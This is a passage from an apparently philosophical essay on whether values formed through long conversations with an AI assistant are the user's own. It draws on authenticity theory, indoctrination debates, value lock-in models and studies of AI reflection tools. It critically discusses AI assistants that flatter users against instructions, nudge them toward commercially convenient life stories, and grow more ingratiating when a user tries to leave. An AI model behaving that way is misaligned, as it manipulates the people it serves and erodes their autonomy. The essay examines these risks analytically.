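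Like an AI assistant, a sister remembers selectively and says how events connect. But most people have several such witnesses and can check their conflicting memories against one another. If an assistant both holds the record and writes the summary, its user can check the summary only by reading the record. Ten years of conversation would fill many volumes, and the easiest way to search them would be to ask the assistant.

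The sister is also a character in the story she tells, so when she says that her brother left the law because he hated it, people who know her may recall that she never liked his colleagues. An assistant's summary can be accurate in every line and still leave out the assistant's own role. "The year you learned to rest" may be a true description of Mara's life at 29, but it omits that her assistant may have spoken well of rest on a hundred evenings that year.

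Timing matters as well, because a journaling app can offer an interpretation the same night, while a friend usually offers one some time after the event. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, warn that early summaries may remove the ambiguity people need to interpret their own experience. After analysing six widely used journaling apps and surveying users, they concluded that too much automation can erode people's ability to make sense of their lives for themselves. They recommend that the user start the reflection and that the software leave room for several interpretations.

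Few experiments have tested whether this happens, and most were short. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a plain survey form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked to the agent were slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful afterwards (standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08). They also scored higher on career flexibility and, a month later, on how widely they were exploring careers.

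Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies. The agent was instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it praised participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise was not linked to any outcome. The people whom the agent pressed most often to make a decision ended up the most doubtful, but this is only a correlation, and hesitant people may have attracted more pressing. The researchers who ran the trial had suggested another explanation, that writing alone gives people a stronger sense that their reflections are their own. If so, the articulation constraint is incomplete, because a person can explain herself as fully to an agent as on a form and still feel less ownership of the result. But the trial did not measure whether participants ended up with someone else's values, which is different from feeling unsettled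 about a career.

In *DiaryMate*, an earlier study that Nepal and colleagues cite, people wrote journal entries with a language model and adopted its emotional framing in place of their own. Something similar appears in *StorySage*, where Talaei, Hippler and colleagues (2025) tested a system that interviews people about their memories and writes their autobiographies against a simpler one. Twenty-eight people each had two 15-minute interviews with one of the systems and read the results. Those who used StorySage rated their autobiographies as more complete and felt more able to steer the process. One woman said it wrote a better biography than she could have written herself. Another said the tone "didn't feel like me", and a few people using either system thought it overstated the emotion in their memories. This matters for the reality constraint because an account can get every fact about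 an event right and still include a feeling the person never had.

Tools can at least keep track of who said what. Meng, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing*, tested a memoir chatbot on 20 older people with cognitive impairment, half of whom used a version without the personalised help. The software labelled words as spoken by the person, paraphrased or generated. Psychiatrists who did not know the groupings read only each person's own words, and rated the memoirs of those who had the full chatbot more highly. The study was small, lasted one session and was not randomised. The labels are a good idea, but they record only who produced the words. If the chatbot asks about a wedding and not about a strike, what the person says about the wedding is in her own words, but the chatbot chose the subject.

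### Choosing among true stories

Suppose Mara failed an audition at 27 and gave the best concert of her life at 28, to sixty people. At 30 she nursed her father for a year and hardly played, and at 32 she turned down a tour. An assistant could connect these events as the story of a woman who pushed herself for other people's approval, learned from her father's illness what mattered, and finally said no. Or it could tell the story of a gifted player who lost her nerve after one bad day, proved she could still play well, and let a year of grief turn into a habit of staying home. Both stories fit the facts, and she could explain herself fluently with either. The reality constraint would exclude a story in which she never passed an audition because the judges were plotting against her, but it doesn't rule out either of these.

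IAI's *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves* reports critics' complaints that life stories are selective, are interpretive, and reshape the past to suit the plot. A good record helps correct the reshaping. Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) gives the example of John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon. When the missing tapes turned up, they showed that Dean was right about the positions people had taken but wrong about what they had said. Mara's assistant could correct errors like his, but it would not remove selection, which even honest storytelling requires. Strawson's model of honest storytelling is a gifted and impartial historian, who chooses among the facts without distorting them.

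The tests of StorySage show that an AI-written autobiography can be accurate and still leave out many of a person's memories. In simulated interviews using GPT-4o, almost 99 per cent of the claims in a simpler system's autobiographies were supported by what the simulated person had said, but the text covered only 62 per cent of that person's memories. StorySage was about equally accurate and covered 96 per cent. The simulation included only four people, and another language model judged the accuracy. The human participants noticed the difference in completeness, but they were reading about conversations they had just finished. Mara would be reading about her late twenties, so she might find omissions harder to notice.

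Influence on how a person interprets her past also affects what she does next. *Stories and Selves* (2024) argues that stories both make sense of past events and offer templates for action. If Mara sees herself as the woman who finally said no, declining the next invitation to play is in character and accepting it would be a relapse. If she sees herself as the player who lost her nerve, accepting it would be a recovery. The company in version A would gain from the first story, and it could get her to adopt that story without telling her anything false.

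Human co-authors also choose among true stories. A mentor in version D might have chosen the same one, but he would have told it because he thought, perhaps wrongly, that it explained Mara's life. In version A she heard it because it kept her talking, and in version B because she had given high ratings to similar things when she was tired. Neither of these reasons has much to do with whether the story is the best account of her.

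Schechtman's constraints apply to the finished story, so they miss this difference. But she could also apply the reality constraint to how the story was made. Mara's adviser had a commercial reason to praise quiet evenings. That is an important fact about her life, so a story that omits it fits the facts less well than one that includes it. On this reading, the quiet life in version A is less fully hers while she leaves the company out of her story, and becomes more fully hers if she includes it and the story still makes sense to her. Christman's 2009 test would give a similar answer and has the same weakness, since Mara's own standards decide what makes sense. The reality constraint does help if her story has room for everything except the cello that drives her from the room, because her friend can point to that without having to claim that his standards are better than hers.

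### People who do not live by stories

Strawson thinks the whole approach generalises from one kind of person. He denies both that people naturally experience their lives as stories and that they must do so to live well. People he calls Diachronic feel that their present self existed in the distant past and will exist in the future. Someone he calls Episodic may remember falling out of a boat and the water rushing up, and know that it happened to the same human being, but not feel that it happened to the self now remembering it. Strawson describes himself as fairly Episodic. He has no sense of his life as a narrative and no interest in what he has made of it, and he cares about how he is now.

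Mackenzie and Poltera reply to Strawson with the case of Elyn Saks, a law professor who has written about her schizophrenia. They argue that her illness shows what truly episodic experience is like and why it undermines a person's identity. This seems unfair to Strawson, whose Episodics plan, keep promises and know who they are. Lukić (2024) makes the milder criticism that Strawson shows the limits of the narrative view without offering a valid alternative.

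If Mara is Episodic, asking whether the quiet life fits her story will reveal little, because she doesn't live by one. Sharing Strawson's interest in how he is now would put her close to Frankfurt's view that the history of her preference doesn't matter. But Strawson thinks the past can still shape Episodic people without their explicitly remembering it, as practice shapes a musician's playing. Ten years with an assistant might shape Mara in the same way, and any story she told could leave it out.

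His objection also counts against some of the products. He fears that people who don't naturally see their lives as stories will be thrown off course if others persuade them that they ought to. An app that turns everyone's entries into chapters, with themes and turning points, could do this to many people at once.

### The past returned as a future

Vallor accepts that stories matter but worries about who will write them. She takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that human beings have to make themselves by repeatedly choosing how much of their past to carry forward. She compares AI systems to mirrors because they learn patterns from data people have already produced and reflect those patterns back. She writes in her 2024 book, as quoted in New York Journal of Books' *The AI Mirror*, that such a system predicts you will be "essentially who you have been". Lee (2025)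 reads her main point as a warning against mistaking these backward-looking projections for accounts of what is possible.

A milder version of the worry still fits Mara, though she looks like a counterexample because she talked to an assistant for ten years and became someone her younger self would hardly have recognised. In version B, what she liked on tired evenings shaped her future at the expense of the rest of her past. The plot she adopted, of the striver who finds peace at home, may also have come largely from other people's lives. Vallor's stronger claim, that these systems can't produce anything really new, is more doubtful, but her worry about life stories doesn't depend on it, because an old and familiar plot is enough to mislead someone about her own life.

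Friends and families also predict that people will stay as they are, often with less evidence than an AI has. Vallor's best reason for treating AI differently is her view that people find new values in empty time, which digital products now fill. As a bored child she picked up her mother's guitar, and she says it came to matter to her because she chose it, not because she already cared about it. Mara's assistant is available every dull evening with something sensible to say, whereas the mentor in version D eventually goes home and leaves Mara the evening to herself.

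## Values as one's own while one can still revise them: lessons from education

Mara was an adult when the assistant began to influence her, whereas a child has no standards until other people supply some. Yet most children grow up to hold values that everyone treats as their own. Philosophers of education have spent decades trying to explain how this is possible, and many of their answers depend less on where a value came from than on whether the person can later revise it.

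The British philosopher R. S. Peters described a paradox in raising children. Adults want children to grow into people who think for themselves, but small children can't follow the reasons for a rule, so adults have to train them in habits first. *Educating for Autonomy* (Abdullayeva, 2020) quotes him as saying that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Peters answered that some habits are intelligent. A boy who takes off his shoes at the door only because everyone does has merely been drilled, but if he knows that it keeps the floor clean, he can see when the rule has no point.

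Abdullayeva objects that this explains how a child becomes competent, but not how the habits become his own. A habit of examining one's other habits doesn't explain this either, because a child can get that habit from adults too. John Stuart Mill's father and Jeremy Bentham trained him in analysis from early childhood. He became expert at it, then fell into a depression in which the habit felt alien to him. Mill resembles Mara, whose assistant also taught her to reason. But he came to question the training that had formed him, and later returned to his father's utilitarianism on grounds he had found in his own experience.

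### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Americans often accuse schools of indoctrinating children. According to *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, these disputes usually end when whoever has the power to decide what counts as indoctrination issues a verdict and enforces it. Neutral criteria for indoctrination would be better, and philosophers have proposed four.

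| Proposed mark | The idea | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The teacher means her pupils to hold a belief whatever the evidence | A teacher who grew up in a sect sincerely thinks she encourages questions, but her pupils leave unable to doubt anything she taught |
| Content | She teaches doctrines, such as a religious or political creed | A biology teacher presents evolution, which is true and well supported, so that his pupils refuse to hear any question about it |
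| Method | She uses drill, repetition or threats in place of reasons | Parents use all of these to keep a toddler out of the road |
| Result | The pupil's mind ends up closed on the subject | A man whose son dies in a war will hear nothing good about the enemy, although nobody taught him this |

Burtt's *Intention Is Not Enough* (2007) argues against the first mark, which I. A. Snook had defended. The last case in the table shows only that a closed mind can have other causes, so a closed mind can still be a mark of indoctrination if the teaching produced it. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena defend this version. On their definition, a person holds a belief closed-mindedly if she cannot or will not give due regard to reasons against it because she is too attached to its being true. Doubting the belief threatens her because it has become part of who she is. A mind can be more or less closed, and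 people can recover. Siegel (2009) discusses the definition at length in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*. A Pomona College page quotes Callan and Arena's explanation of why such teaching is wrong. They say the teacher exploits her greater power over the learner and violates the learner's intellectual autonomy.

Siegel thinks closed-mindedness is a symptom of the real fault, a style of belief that takes too little account of evidence. A person can have this fault without a closed mind, since they might listen to every objection and weigh them all badly.

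Mara listens to her friend and weighs his objections well, so neither definition applies to her, but a third might. *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) defines indoctrination as closed-minded belief that results from "epistemically insulating content". A belief is insulating if it comes with the warning that thinking seriously about the alternatives is stupid or wicked. Teaching of this kind can be true, and it need not bypass anyone's reason. If Mara learned from the assistant that missing music is only vanity coming back, she would see any serious thought of returning as a lapse and so have a reason not to pursue it. That would count against her preference even though the assistant never told her anything false.

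A teacher is also rarely the only influence on a pupil. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) argues that definitions of indoctrination focus too much on one teacher and one pupil, and should include everyone with authority who helps to produce or reinforce a closed mind. This fits version B, where Mara's own ratings, how the company uses them, and perhaps friends with similar assistants could together close her mind without an indoctrinator.

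### Keeping a child's future open

A parent can avoid indoctrinating a child and still leave her able to live only one kind of life. In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. An infant can't choose a trade or a religion, but adults can take away that choice before she is old enough to make it. So adults must hold certain rights in trust for her until she grows up.

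Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which three Amish fathers had been fined for withdrawing their children from school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required attendance until age 16, but the fathers believed that high school would draw their children away from the community's faith and work. The US Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her father's objection. Another child, he wrote, might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Feinberg objected to any education that fits a child for only one way of life, since it closes the others for good.

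Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every future open. Time spent on the violin can't be spent on football, and a child who tries eleven activities for a month each has not really had the chance to be a violinist. Some lives are available only to people whose parents ruled out others early. Mara's ambition at 25 was probably for such a life, since serious musicians tend to start before they can judge whether they want to.

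Mills is right about the number of open doors. But the right to an open future could require only that the child can later see the faults of whatever life her parents start her on, and leave it. The Amish child and the young violinist both begin on a narrow path. Feinberg had reason to worry about whether the Amish child, at 20, could read a contract, find work in a city and know that people live differently there. He had just as much reason to worry about a violinist whose parents took her out of school to practise.

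### Consent from the person the parents made

In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton compares parents to governments, because both have power over people who never agreed to it. Liberals think a government should use its power only in ways that free and equal citizens could accept despite their different religions and ideals. Clayton applies the same standard to parents, who should treat a child in ways she could accept when she looks back as an adult. Teaching her to read and to treat others fairly meets this standard, but enrolling her in her parents' religion does not, since she may reasonably come to reject it.

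Later consent is hard to rely on because parents also shape the adult who gives it. If they raise a daughter to be devout, she will probably be grateful, and the better they do this, the more likely she is to thank them. The Amish ask for a kind of later consent by baptising only people old enough to choose. A young person may refuse, but the community has shaped everyone it asks.

Clayton's test can avoid this by asking what a free and equal person could accept regardless of the ideals she ended up with. The parents then can't secure the answer in advance. But the test no longer depends on what their daughter says, so it judges the parents' conduct and leaves open whether her faith is her own. Likewise, Mara's gratitude in version A does not excuse the company.

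### Looking forward instead of back

If nobody can choose her first values, and her later approval of them may itself be a product of her upbringing, one option is to ignore where values came from. On this revisability view, a value is a person's own as long as she can still question it and give it up. The view keeps Mele's condition about whether a person can shed a value and drops his condition about bypassing.

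Noggle's solution to the paradox of self-creation is to count a child's first values as her own by default. Abdullayeva tests this on his example of Olivia, whose parents raise her to be submissive, and supposes that Olivia cannot resist the desire to submit. It seems wrong to say that Olivia governs her own life when she acts on that desire. Abdullayeva concludes that first values are neither authentic nor inauthentic until the person is able to take a position on them.

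Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers developed the best-known theory of this kind, which they call forward-looking. In their view, values are authentic only relative to an end, and for the values adults instil in a child, that end is that she become a morally responsible agent. Parents may therefore train, coax and insist, as long as what they instil doesn't later undermine her responsibility for what she does. An urge too strong to resist would undermine it, and so would an upbringing that left her without moral concepts, as JoJo's perhaps did.

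Abdullayeva finds this too strict. She argues that if the point of authenticity is moral responsibility, education will push everyone towards one kind of character, which defeats the purpose of educating for autonomy. The theory is also a loose test in Mara's case. She was a responsible adult at 25 and still is at 35, since preferring quiet evenings does not stop anyone from keeping promises or taking responsibility for harm. Her preference for a quiet life easily counts as authentic, but so would almost any hobby a manipulator might give her.

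Liberal political philosophers ask for something broader. John Rawls held that citizens have the power to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth doing in life. He was concerned with how a state should treat people. A just state would have owed Saul of Tarsus the same rights after he became Paul the Apostle, even though almost everything he cared about had changed. Will Kymlicka argues that being able to revise also matters to the person, because people want to lead a life that really is good and can be mistaken about which life that is. They therefore need to be free to examine their beliefs using whatever information, examples and arguments their culture offers.

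Kymlicka requires only that each of a person's values be open to examination, not that she step outside all of them at once. This answers Frankfurt's point that a person who suspends all her convictions has no basis left for deciding. Mara can use her love of honesty to examine her suspicion of applause, and next year use what she learns to examine something else.

### Being able to change course

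Nora Ammann applied the idea to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts whose central claim she also presented at a 2023 workshop as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both. A well-designed system should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, so she can call a change illegitimate without criticizing the new value.

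Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system supplies video after video. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate, Elsa's is largely illegitimate, and Finley's is a mix of the two. Her judgments depend on how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

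Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) poses a dilemma about acquiring new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out who she already was. If they don't, the change doesn't seem to be her own doing. Callard answers that people can act on a reason they only partly understand, as Daniel does when he trusts that there is something in the music he can't yet hear.

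Mara is closer to Finley in versions A and B. At 25 she had no idea what was good about a quiet life, but unlike Elsa, she could have stopped on any evening. Ammann's account does better here if it also requires a person to know that there is a process to stop, which Mara did not know in either version. Being able to stop a process gives a person little control if she does not know it is happening.

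But being able to stop cannot be strictly necessary for directing one's own life. A man who knows he would leave a clinic on the second day, and so checks into one that won't let him out for two weeks, seems to be directing his life well.

### What Mara's friend could check

On the revisability view, her friend has four things to find out. He has partly done the first by asking whether Mara can describe a good day in a musician's life. He should also ask whether she knows about the lives in between, such as playing in a Saturday orchestra or teaching children two afternoons a week. If she can see only a ruinous career or quiet evenings, then she could revise only by reversing everything, and few people do that.

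If Mara left, she would lose more than money and friends. The assistant has ten years of memories of her, and a new adviser would have none, so she would have to explain her father's illness again. She would lose less if she could take the record with her. The assistant's behavior when she tries to cancel also matters, since one tuned for hours of use may become especially good company that week.

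Whether people are really free to leave depends on their skills, as it did for the Amish children. Mara's playing will be rusty, but more importantly, she would need to be able to start a conversation with strangers in a rehearsal room, take criticism, and make up her mind while still unsure.

She also needs contact with people who disagree with her standard as well as her conclusion. Her friend thinks music was worth more than she allows, and she can answer him by pointing to her wish for applause. A fellow player who saw nothing wrong with wanting applause would be harder to answer. A teacher can arrange this kind of disagreement for a class by assigning an author who rejects what the others take for granted.

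Even if Mara does well on all four, the friend will know only that revision looks possible. He would learn more from her record. If in ten years she has several times kept an opinion that the assistant argued against, or dropped one that it supported, then she can revise her views. One person's record may contain few such cases, but the company has the records of everyone like her. If a fair number of its users leave their quiet evenings for something else, staying is more likely to be a choice for those who stay. If almost nobody ever leaves, the company has a reason to doubt that users can, although the figures would be the same if the life were very good.

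### Commitments that nobody wants to be able to drop

A mother may be unable to bring herself to abandon her child, and think it wicked to seriously consider doing so, yet her love seems as much her own as anything could be. If a value is hers only while she can give it up, then her love is not her own, though her taste in curtains is. Frankfurt instead thought that what a person cannot bring herself to do shows where she stands better than what she merely happens to choose. The example is also a problem for the definition of insulating content, because her love too comes with a warning against considering the alternative.

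Defenders of revisability can weaken the requirement. The mother can question her love in the sense that matters to them, for instance by asking whether she is smothering the child or whether the child would be better off at a school far away. She would also notice any reasons to change, so she could change how she loves even if she can't stop loving. Olivia, by contrast, cannot use any reason against her wish to submit, however good the reason is. This distinction is reasonable, but the test is now whether someone can respond to reasons rather than whether she can leave, which brings the view close to Wolf's.

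The weakened view also has difficulty with Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed. Suppose the brainwashers had left her able to question her new devotion to work and, with some effort, to shed it. The view seems to imply that the devotion is hers on the morning she wakes up with it, before she has questioned anything. That is hard to believe, though it is easier to believe after five years in which she has had good occasions to drop it and hasn't. So if being able to revise a foreign value makes it one's own, it does so gradually, as one uses that ability. Mara has lived the quiet life for some time, but she was mostly in the assistant's company when she had occasion to reconsider it.

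### When revision is possible and nobody wants it

Two papers from 2026 describe how an assistant might leave people free to change their values yet make change unlikely, a danger both call value lock-in. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should adapt to each user, but she admits that they could make people's current values so comfortable that they never consider others. She adds that autonomy requires the capacity to form, evaluate and revise one's preferences, not just having them satisfied.

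*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models this mathematically. It represents a person's values as a point in space. Her assistant estimates that point from her past and, at each step, moves the estimate part of the way towards her current values. Talking to the assistant pulls her values back towards the estimate. The values that would serve her best in her society slowly drift, and experience pulls her own values after them. In the full simulation, a thousand such people also influence one another.

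For one person and a steady drift, the model has an exact solution:

*distance behind = drift per step × (α + λ) / (λ × w)*

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate, and w is how quickly she learns from experience. At the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), she trails the best values by 40 steps' worth of drift. She would trail by 20 if the assistant had no pull, and by 120 if α were 0.5.

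She would not notice this by watching the assistant. The gap between her values and its estimate of them depends only on the drift and on λ, so it is the same 10 steps' worth whether the pull is weak or strong. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it seems to understand them. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which she keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree, while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the gap between them. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in society, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while people with a strong pull stayed badly out of step but used their assistants as much as ever.

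These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the simulation contains no real users. The model assumes a pull towards the past and that one set of values suits a society best. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not prescribing values and that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity. The model also doesn't explain how Mara changed, since an assistant of this kind would have held her to music at 25. Such an assistant would help explain why she stays in the quiet life after settling into it.

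Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how lock-in can happen inside one person's thinking. When people replace a rich value with an explicit measure, they begin to notice only what the measure records. A school that cares about grades stops noticing curiosity, and so loses the evidence that grades are a poor measure. Mara's question about applause is useful, but because it is so precise, it may likewise draw her attention to who was clapping and away from what it was like to play.

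If a person doesn't want to change a preference, that alone is little evidence that it isn't her own. Happily married people are free to leave and don't want to, and nobody thinks their marriages are less their own. Needing constant upkeep isn't good evidence either, since a monk's faith needs prayers several times a day. Suspicion needs more specific grounds, such as a measure that makes its own faults hard to see or an adviser that agrees with her because it copied her.

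### Who directs the revising?

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values no longer fit her surroundings, an assistant should reduce its influence on her and update its estimate of her faster. This works in their model, but a real assistant would have to judge which values fit. It would reduce its influence on people whose values it thought outdated and keep influencing the rest. If the company's engineers believed that current conditions call for rest, the assistant would not help Mara reconsider.

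Gârbacea would let users inspect, correct or delete what the system has learned about them. She would also have systems show people views that challenge their own, and points out that many people don't want to be trapped. These are good measures against an outdated estimate of what someone wants. But if Mara deleted her profile at 35, she would still have her own memories, and when the assistant asked what she enjoys, she would tell it about her evenings.

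Gârbacea also warns of what she calls preference laundering, in which a system's own objectives gradually become its user's preferences. This can happen even when the user revises her preferences, and the revising can be part of how it happens. Suppose the assistant in version A invites Mara to review her life every January. It asks whether she is still happy, lists the alternatives honestly, and encourages her to change anything she likes. She takes the review seriously and sometimes changes something, such as her bedtime, but every year she confirms the quiet life. She might pass all four of her friend's checks, and she would even have a record of revising her preferences. Her friend would do better to check whether the questions ever mention music, and to ask to write next January's himself.

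## AI help with reflection and with changing oneself on purpose

In version A, the assistant's offer of a yearly review was suspect because a company stood to gain from Mara's answer. A sincere review could be very useful. People make some of the largest decisions of their lives while tired, frightened or eager to please, and many would like help to think more clearly or to become the kind of person they admire. If AI can give that help, someone's values might be more her own after ten years of talking to it than they were at the start.

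### The case for help

The optimistic view starts from the claim that people reflect badly without help. By the time Mara was 25, other people had already shaped her standards. She had probably heard much more from players who succeeded than from players who gave up and were glad, and anyone in her circle who doubted that music was worth the sacrifice had a reason to keep quiet. Even without AI, she would not have worked everything out for herself, so a critic who compares her at 35 with a woman who did is using an unrealistic baseline.

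Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, list ordinary conditions that make people deliberate badly, such as lack of sleep, a missed meal, heat and noise. They think software could warn users about these conditions. It could also point out unsupported beliefs, words used in two senses and arguments that don't follow. A friend could do some of this, but friends often have a stake in the answer, and people hide shameful thoughts from them. An assistant not tuned for profit would not have that stake, and it would be available at any hour.

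In his paper "Liberal AI", Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, points out that classical liberals defended freedom of choice partly because they thought the chooser knows best, according to Cosmos Institute's critique *Brave New Nudge*. An AI system that can identify her biases and predict what she will regret may judge better than she does. It would steer her towards what it calculates she really wants but leave every option open. The critic thinks the greatest danger is that such a system would work, and people would gradually stop wanting to overrule it.

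Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, is similarly hopeful about helping people make decisions they would endorse. Among other ideas, it suggests training recommendation systems on users' considered values and long-term approval rather than on what holds their attention today. That would replace the company's target in version A with one closer to Mara's own.

The best part of the case for AI help with reflection doesn't require AI to know what is good for anyone. Suppose Mara dreads auditions because she believes that one bad audition ends a career. If an AI assistant shows her that this is false and the dread fades, it has corrected an error without giving her someone else's values or making her less independent.

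### What a person would want if she knew more

Several philosophers have tried to say what people would want without such errors. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings all the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moments. The man who has feared dogs since childhood would keep reminding himself, in the park as well as at home, how few dogs bite. Brandt thought people acquire many desires by mistake, for example by generalising from untypical cases. If Mara lost interest in music because she heard mostly about poor and bitter musicians, she may have made this mistake.

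In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the better-informed self acts as an adviser. His traveller Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew everything about his condition would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of him would want him to want in his real circumstances. This can differ from what the informed version wants for himself. A fully informed Mara might have no use for cello lessons, but could still want the actual Mara to take some.

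Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed something similar in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky also saw that an extrapolated wish could be so far from someone's present outlook that nobody could explain it to her.

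These are mostly theories of what is good for people or what they really want, but they suggest a test of authenticity, by which a value is a person's own if she would keep it after full and informed reflection. Like Frankfurt's account, this test ignores where the value came from, but it doesn't rely on what she approves of now. Nobody can reflect on everything, but an honest assistant might help her get part of the way.

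### Assistants that ask questions

Lara and Deckers reject two designs before proposing their own. In what they call exhaustive enhancement, a machine settles moral questions and people obey it. They object that people would never agree on which moral theory to build in, and that the machine would fix today's opinions in place. In auxiliary enhancement, the user supplies the values and the system works out what they imply. A Catholic, for example, could consult an adviser designed by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers object that this user learns little, because the system does the reasoning, and that nothing encourages her to question her initial values.

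In their own Socratic design, the user proposes an answer to her problem, the system looks for weak points in it, and she makes the final decision. Their sample questions include "Is this your last reason?" and "Do you know that this is not a common value?" Lara later argued in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* against companion robots that would nudge people towards justice by exploiting their mental shortcuts. The user could always resist, but the nudges work by bypassing her ability to deliberate.

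In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) explains why a question from outside need not threaten a person's ownership of her views. In a standard philosophical example he uses, someone who checks her watch at noon and sees that it shows noon seems to know the time. But when asked whether she knows it if the watch is broken and happens to show the right time, most people conclude that she doesn't. They then often give up the idea that knowledge is just a true belief with a good reason behind it. This change of mind is their own whether the question came from a teacher, a book or a machine, because they answered it using their own judgment.

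Koralus holds that human reason aims at what he calls erotetic equilibrium (*erotetic* means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. She needn't consider them all, but she should respond to those that arise. Outside help preserves her autonomy if it helps her reach such judgements. Some questions lead people away from them. For example, a food-delivery app that asks a hurried customer whether he has seen today's most popular dishes may make him order one for fear of missing out, a motive he would drop if he thought about it.

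He takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. The tutor's opinions influence which questions come up, but a student may be unable to tell what those opinions are, and may finish the course disagreeing with the tutor. The tutor has succeeded if the student's view no longer depends on avoiding a question.

This account depends on what counts as an appropriate range of questions, and Koralus accepts that nobody can settle that completely. He leaves much of it to communities of people who seek the truth together and develop a shared sense of what one ought to ask. Users would control their own assistants and choose which communities' questions the assistants draw on. This could help Mara, who keeps her preference whatever she is asked about applause but may never have faced the questions a happy orchestral player would ask. She would need some reason to look for those questions, though, and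 an assistant that had taught her to distrust performers would have given her a reason not to.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that any Socratic assistant could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. The question about common values illustrates his point because it makes people with unusual aims defend themselves more often than people with ordinary ones. If an assistant had asked Mara that question regularly from age 25, it would have challenged her ambition far more than her liking for quiet evenings.

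### What trials have measured

Few trials have tested whether AI can help people examine their values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman came close in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot tried to find the value behind each answer, and participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. That is encouraging, but people may also feel well represented by a flattering description of themselves.

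In a trial that Nepal and colleagues re-examined in 2026, young adults who discussed their careers with an AI agent ended slightly less committed to their plans than those who filled in a form. This is a reason not to assume that more conversation means better reflection, but the result is hard to interpret. A person who has just seen a weakness in her plan ought to feel less committed to it, so lower commitment could be a sign of good reflection or of confusion.

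Coaching trials have given clearer results because participants name their target at the start. In 2021, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues reported a trial of a smartphone app in which a chatbot coached 1,523 people for three months to help them change their personalities. Most wanted to be less anxious, more conscientious or more outgoing. A comparison group waited a month before starting, and reported less change in that time than those already using the app. People who wanted more of a trait reported a moderate increase in it (a standardised change of 0.52), and their friends, relatives and partners noticed a smaller increase (0.35). People who wanted less of a trait reported a change of similar size, but those around them didn't reliably see it.

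The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended. By then the comparison group had used the app too, so the trial cannot show how much of the lasting change the coaching caused. Participants had volunteered to change, and people who have announced a goal may be inclined to report progress. The observers' ratings make it less likely that such reporting explains all of the change.

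Nicky Terblanche and colleagues (2022) compared how well AI and human coaches helped people reach goals they had set. They ran two ten-month trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot, each with its own control group. Both coached groups did better than their control groups, and by the end the chatbot had done as well as the human coaches. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a chatbot or a human, which weakens the comparison between the two.

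People can ask for a change in themselves and get something like it with the help of software, but neither trial was designed to find out what else changed. Someone who asks to become more conscientious may also become impatient with untidy friends. Stieger's participants chose from a short list of traits, and the chatbot had no authority to reinterpret their choice, whereas an assistant that discusses everything with its user for ten years can reinterpret her request many times.

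### Reflection can end in more than one place

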